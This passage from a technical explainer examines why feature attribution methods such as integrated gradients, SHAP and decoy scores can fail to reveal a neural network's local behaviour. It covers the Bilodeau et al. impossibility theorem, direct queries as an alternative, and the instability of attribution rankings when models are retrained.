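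Averaging over references doesn't help either. For a single feature, expected gradients give F(x) − E[F(x′)]. With references spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the rising function gets 0.5 and the falling one 0.3. But the falling function would also get 0.5 if it started at −0.5 instead of 0 and climbed in a straight line to 1.2 at x = 0.8, with its values above 0.8 unchanged.

### The theorem

The theorem covers complete and linear methods, whether they use one reference or average over many. Linearity here also means that if a function depends on only one feature, that feature gets all the credit.

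There are two assumptions:

1. The class of models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions that behave one way near the input and another way further off. ReLU networks easily meet this condition.
2. The reference distribution puts some weight outside the neighbourhood of the input that the question is about. This excludes the trick with the reference at 0.9.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of hypothesis tests. A test is any rule that takes the attributions and chooses between two answers, such as "the output rises when this feature increases a little" and "it falls". The rule may use a random number. Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rises" among all functions in the class that do rise. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falls" among all those that fall. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "falls" with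 probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem says that no test based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

When a rising function and a falling function have the same attributions, the test can't distinguish them, so it outputs "falls" with the same probability h for both. Its sensitivity is therefore at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h. Giving the test the prediction as well wouldn't help, since the functions in the table all return 1 at the input.

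The same reasoning applies to other questions about nearby behaviour, such as whether the output depends on a feature at all.

With more features, the proof needs pairs of functions that agree on the whole list of attributions. One can build them by starting from any function G with the desired behaviour near the input x, and adding a correction for each feature:

F(x) = G(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ)

Each cᵢ is 0 near the input's value of feature i, so F and G are identical near the input. Further away, where some of the references lie, cᵢ is nonzero. By linearity, the correction changes the attribution of feature i by −E[cᵢ(x′ᵢ)], so scaling cᵢ or reversing its sign can give that attribution any value.

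For example, G = x₁x₂ has IG attributions of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0). Suppose we add −0.5 · ReLU(0.8 − x₁) and 0.625 · ReLU(0.8 − x₂) to G. Both terms are 0 when x₁ and x₂ are above 0.8, so the function still equals x₁x₂ around the input. But the attributions are now 0.9 and 0, and a reader would probably conclude that x₂ doesn't matter.

The theorem limits what a reader can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Other papers have misstated it. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so methods must disagree. Another paper, on correlated features, describes it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but IG satisfies both.

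### Experiments and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on tabular data and on images. They examined whether the output responds to a feature near the explained input and, if so, how. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show correct detections against false alarms as the attribution threshold varies, with guessing giving a diagonal line.

IG and SHAP, a widely used approximation of Shapley values, were often close to that diagonal. On the images, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input) were often close to it too. The theorem doesn't apply to these three methods, so it can't fully explain the poor results. A single number per pixel may be a weak guide to what a large network does over a neighbourhood of some width.

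Their alternative is to state the question exactly and test it on the network. To find out whether a 10% higher income would raise the applicant's score, one raises the income by 10% and runs the network again. In the table, one extra evaluation at 1.1 distinguishes all three functions.

Questions about a whole neighbourhood need more queries. If the output behaves unexpectedly in a fraction q of the neighbourhood, n random queries all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in 10,000, 20,000 queries have an 86% chance of finding the behaviour, and a 90% chance takes about 23,000. IG usually needs far fewer gradients than that, though the two calculations serve different purposes.

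Direct queries have limits too. The person running them has to choose which features to change, by how much and in what combinations, but people often look at a saliency map because they don't yet know what to ask. The changed inputs can also be as unnatural as those in an ablation test.

### Is the theorem only about strange functions?

Sensitivity and specificity are defined here as minimums over every function in the class, so one awkward pair of functions is enough to ruin them. A test could still be right about nearly every network people train. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features, makes the related argument that the result is unsurprising, because the theorem assumes highly complex functions that separate scores could hardly be expected to describe. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but this overlooks the direct queries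 they propose.

The functions can be simple, though. One ReLU was enough for the falling function, and two to change the attributions of x₁x₂. Ordinary image classifiers also have roughly the required shape. Their logits tend to rise early in the path and then level off, so most of the total that IG divides up comes from images far from the input.

How often training produces misleading cases is a separate question. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) discusses it for feature visualisation, a technique that generates images to show what a part of a network responds to. The paper's counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Estimating how likely they are in practice would require knowing the distribution of networks that training on realistic data produces, which the paper leaves as an open problem. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, but any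 such result depends on which functions one averages over.

A restriction on the functions can restore the link between attribution and nearby behaviour. Suppose a function of one feature has a slope that changes by at most K per unit of x. If the feature has moved a distance D from its reference and received an attribution A, its average slope over that distance is A/D, and the slope at the input satisfies

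slope at the input ≥ A/D − KD/2

With A = D = 1, the output must be rising at the input if K is below 2. The bound does not rule out the falling function because that function's slope changes abruptly at the corner. The bound gets tighter as the reference moves closer to the input, provided A/D stays the same.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for tabular data. It starts from the set of functions that a user considers possible and that match the prediction. An explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that also match it strictly reduces the set's complexity, meaning its ability to fit random labels. The plain gradient is not informative over all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, because one can change any function's gradient at the explained input by altering the function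 only in a tiny region around that input, which leaves its ability to fit labels elsewhere intact. The gradient becomes informative if the functions' slopes and curvature have low enough limits.

Their standard is demanding. A gradient can correctly give the effect of a tiny change and still fail, only because it reveals nothing about other inputs. They suggest that developers could vouch that the function is simple, or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Without such assurances, they consider current explanations unsuitable for audits and for the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act.

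### Does the user want a local prediction?

Many users want to divide an output among the features, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution, which divides one prediction among the features, from asking how the prediction would change if someone altered a feature. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) draws a similar line between attribution and average causal effects. In its example, two health factors, one of them sleep duration, together raise a prediction by 11%, although their average effects add up to only 9%. An attribution method might divide the 11% into 6.5% and 4.5%, but neither share predicts the effect of another hour of sleep.

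On this reading, an attribution of 1 is right for all three functions in the table, because the move from 0 to 1 accounts for the whole output in each. It is a mistake to read a positive attribution as advice to increase the feature, but an easy one to make, especially for someone who has just been refused a loan.

*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an essay for practitioners, argues more generally that a method shouldn't be abandoned just because it misleads in some scenario, if it does more good than harm overall. The essay acknowledges that nobody has measured this balance. It also points out that for an additive model, plotting a feature's SHAP values against the feature's values across many inputs reproduces the model's curve for that feature.

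Such a plot would distinguish the rising function from the falling one because it uses attributions at many inputs, while the theorem concerns attributions at a single input. For a single feature with a fixed reference, the attribution at 1.1 minus the attribution at 1 is F(1.1) − F(1). The plot therefore recovers local behaviour by evaluating the model at nearby inputs, much as a direct query does.

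### What follows for decoy scores

The theorem doesn't cover decoy scores, because they are neither complete nor linear. They aren't complete because they don't add up to a change in output. They aren't linear because each score is a range across decoys, and the range of a sum can differ from the sum of the ranges. Suppose a pixel's gradients in two decoys are 1 and −1 for one function, and −1 and 1 for another. Its score is 2 for each function but 0 for their sum.

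A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still fail. *Prospector Heads* (2024), a method for attributing the predictions of large models, cites the theorem as a main reason for avoiding both axioms. This removes one known obstacle, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME also fall outside the theorem, and they were still near chance on images.

For decoy scores, a short argument that is in neither Lu and colleagues' paper nor Bilodeau and colleagues' shows that they fail on one of the same questions. Let x₀ be the explained input, and compare F with

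F̃(x) = 2F(x₀) − F(x)

The two functions have the same output at x₀, but F̃ falls wherever F rises. They can share every layer up to the matched one, so they have the same decoys. With plain gradients, SmoothGrad or IG, every saliency value changes sign, so the largest and smallest values swap places and the range stays the same. F and F̃ therefore have identical decoy scores. No test based on those scores alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing whether the output rises or falls.

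Decoy scores also can't always show whether a pixel matters at all. With plain gradients, a pixel with a large constant influence scores 0, the same as one the network doesn't use. A score above 0 does prove that the network uses the pixel somewhere, because the gradient must be nonzero in at least one decoy. Finding out whether decoys do better on such questions in trained networks would take an experiment like Bilodeau and colleagues'.

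### Correlated features and retraining

Another limit appears when someone trains the network again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and ratio of debt to income. They rank features by their overall importance in a model, for example the average size of their attributions, and define three properties:

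- **Faithful.** If one feature is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- **Complete.** The ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

"Complete" has nothing to do with attributions adding up here, and "stable" refers to retraining, not to small changes in the input.

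No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if training can produce models that rely on some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose income matters more than the debt ratio in model A, and less in model B. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say income. If the ranking is stable, it also places income higher for B. But a ranking faithful to B must place the debt ratio higher, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer.

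They expect collinear features to meet this condition because either one can largely replace the other. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the opposite ranking. This is easy in a fully connected network, where one can exchange the weights of two inputs. A convolutional network applies the same weights across the image, so one can't generally exchange two pixels this way. The result for neural networks still depends on what training does.

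Averaging over models gives up completeness to gain stability. In DASH (unrelated to DANCE), Caraker and colleagues train many models from different random seeds and average each feature's importance across them. If each of two interchangeable features dominates in half the models, their averages are equal and they tie in the ranking.

In one test with artificial data, single models ordered correlated pairs of features differently from one training run to the next in 16% to 19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models cut this to between 3% and 4%. Averaging did help, but this result isn't an example of the tie. If the features had been interchangeable, their averages would have differed only by chance, and their order would still have flipped half the time. More likely, the particular training data gave a slight advantage to one feature in each pair, and averaging made that difference visible.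 Users need a rule for declaring ties between nearly equal features, and Caraker and colleagues use a statistical test on the differences between models.

The theorem concerns overall importance, but retraining can also change the maps of single predictions. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms, trained on the same data from different seeds. All were accurate, yet the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The study connects this with implementation invariance, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function. Equally accurate networks usually compute somewhat different functions, so each map may be correct for its own network.

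No choice of reference input can remove the variation in saliency maps between networks trained on the same data, because expected gradients average over references within one network. Averaging over networks reduces the variation, but the result describes what training on those data tends to produce. When a particular network has refused an applicant, the relevant map is still that network's own, even if retraining would have changed it.
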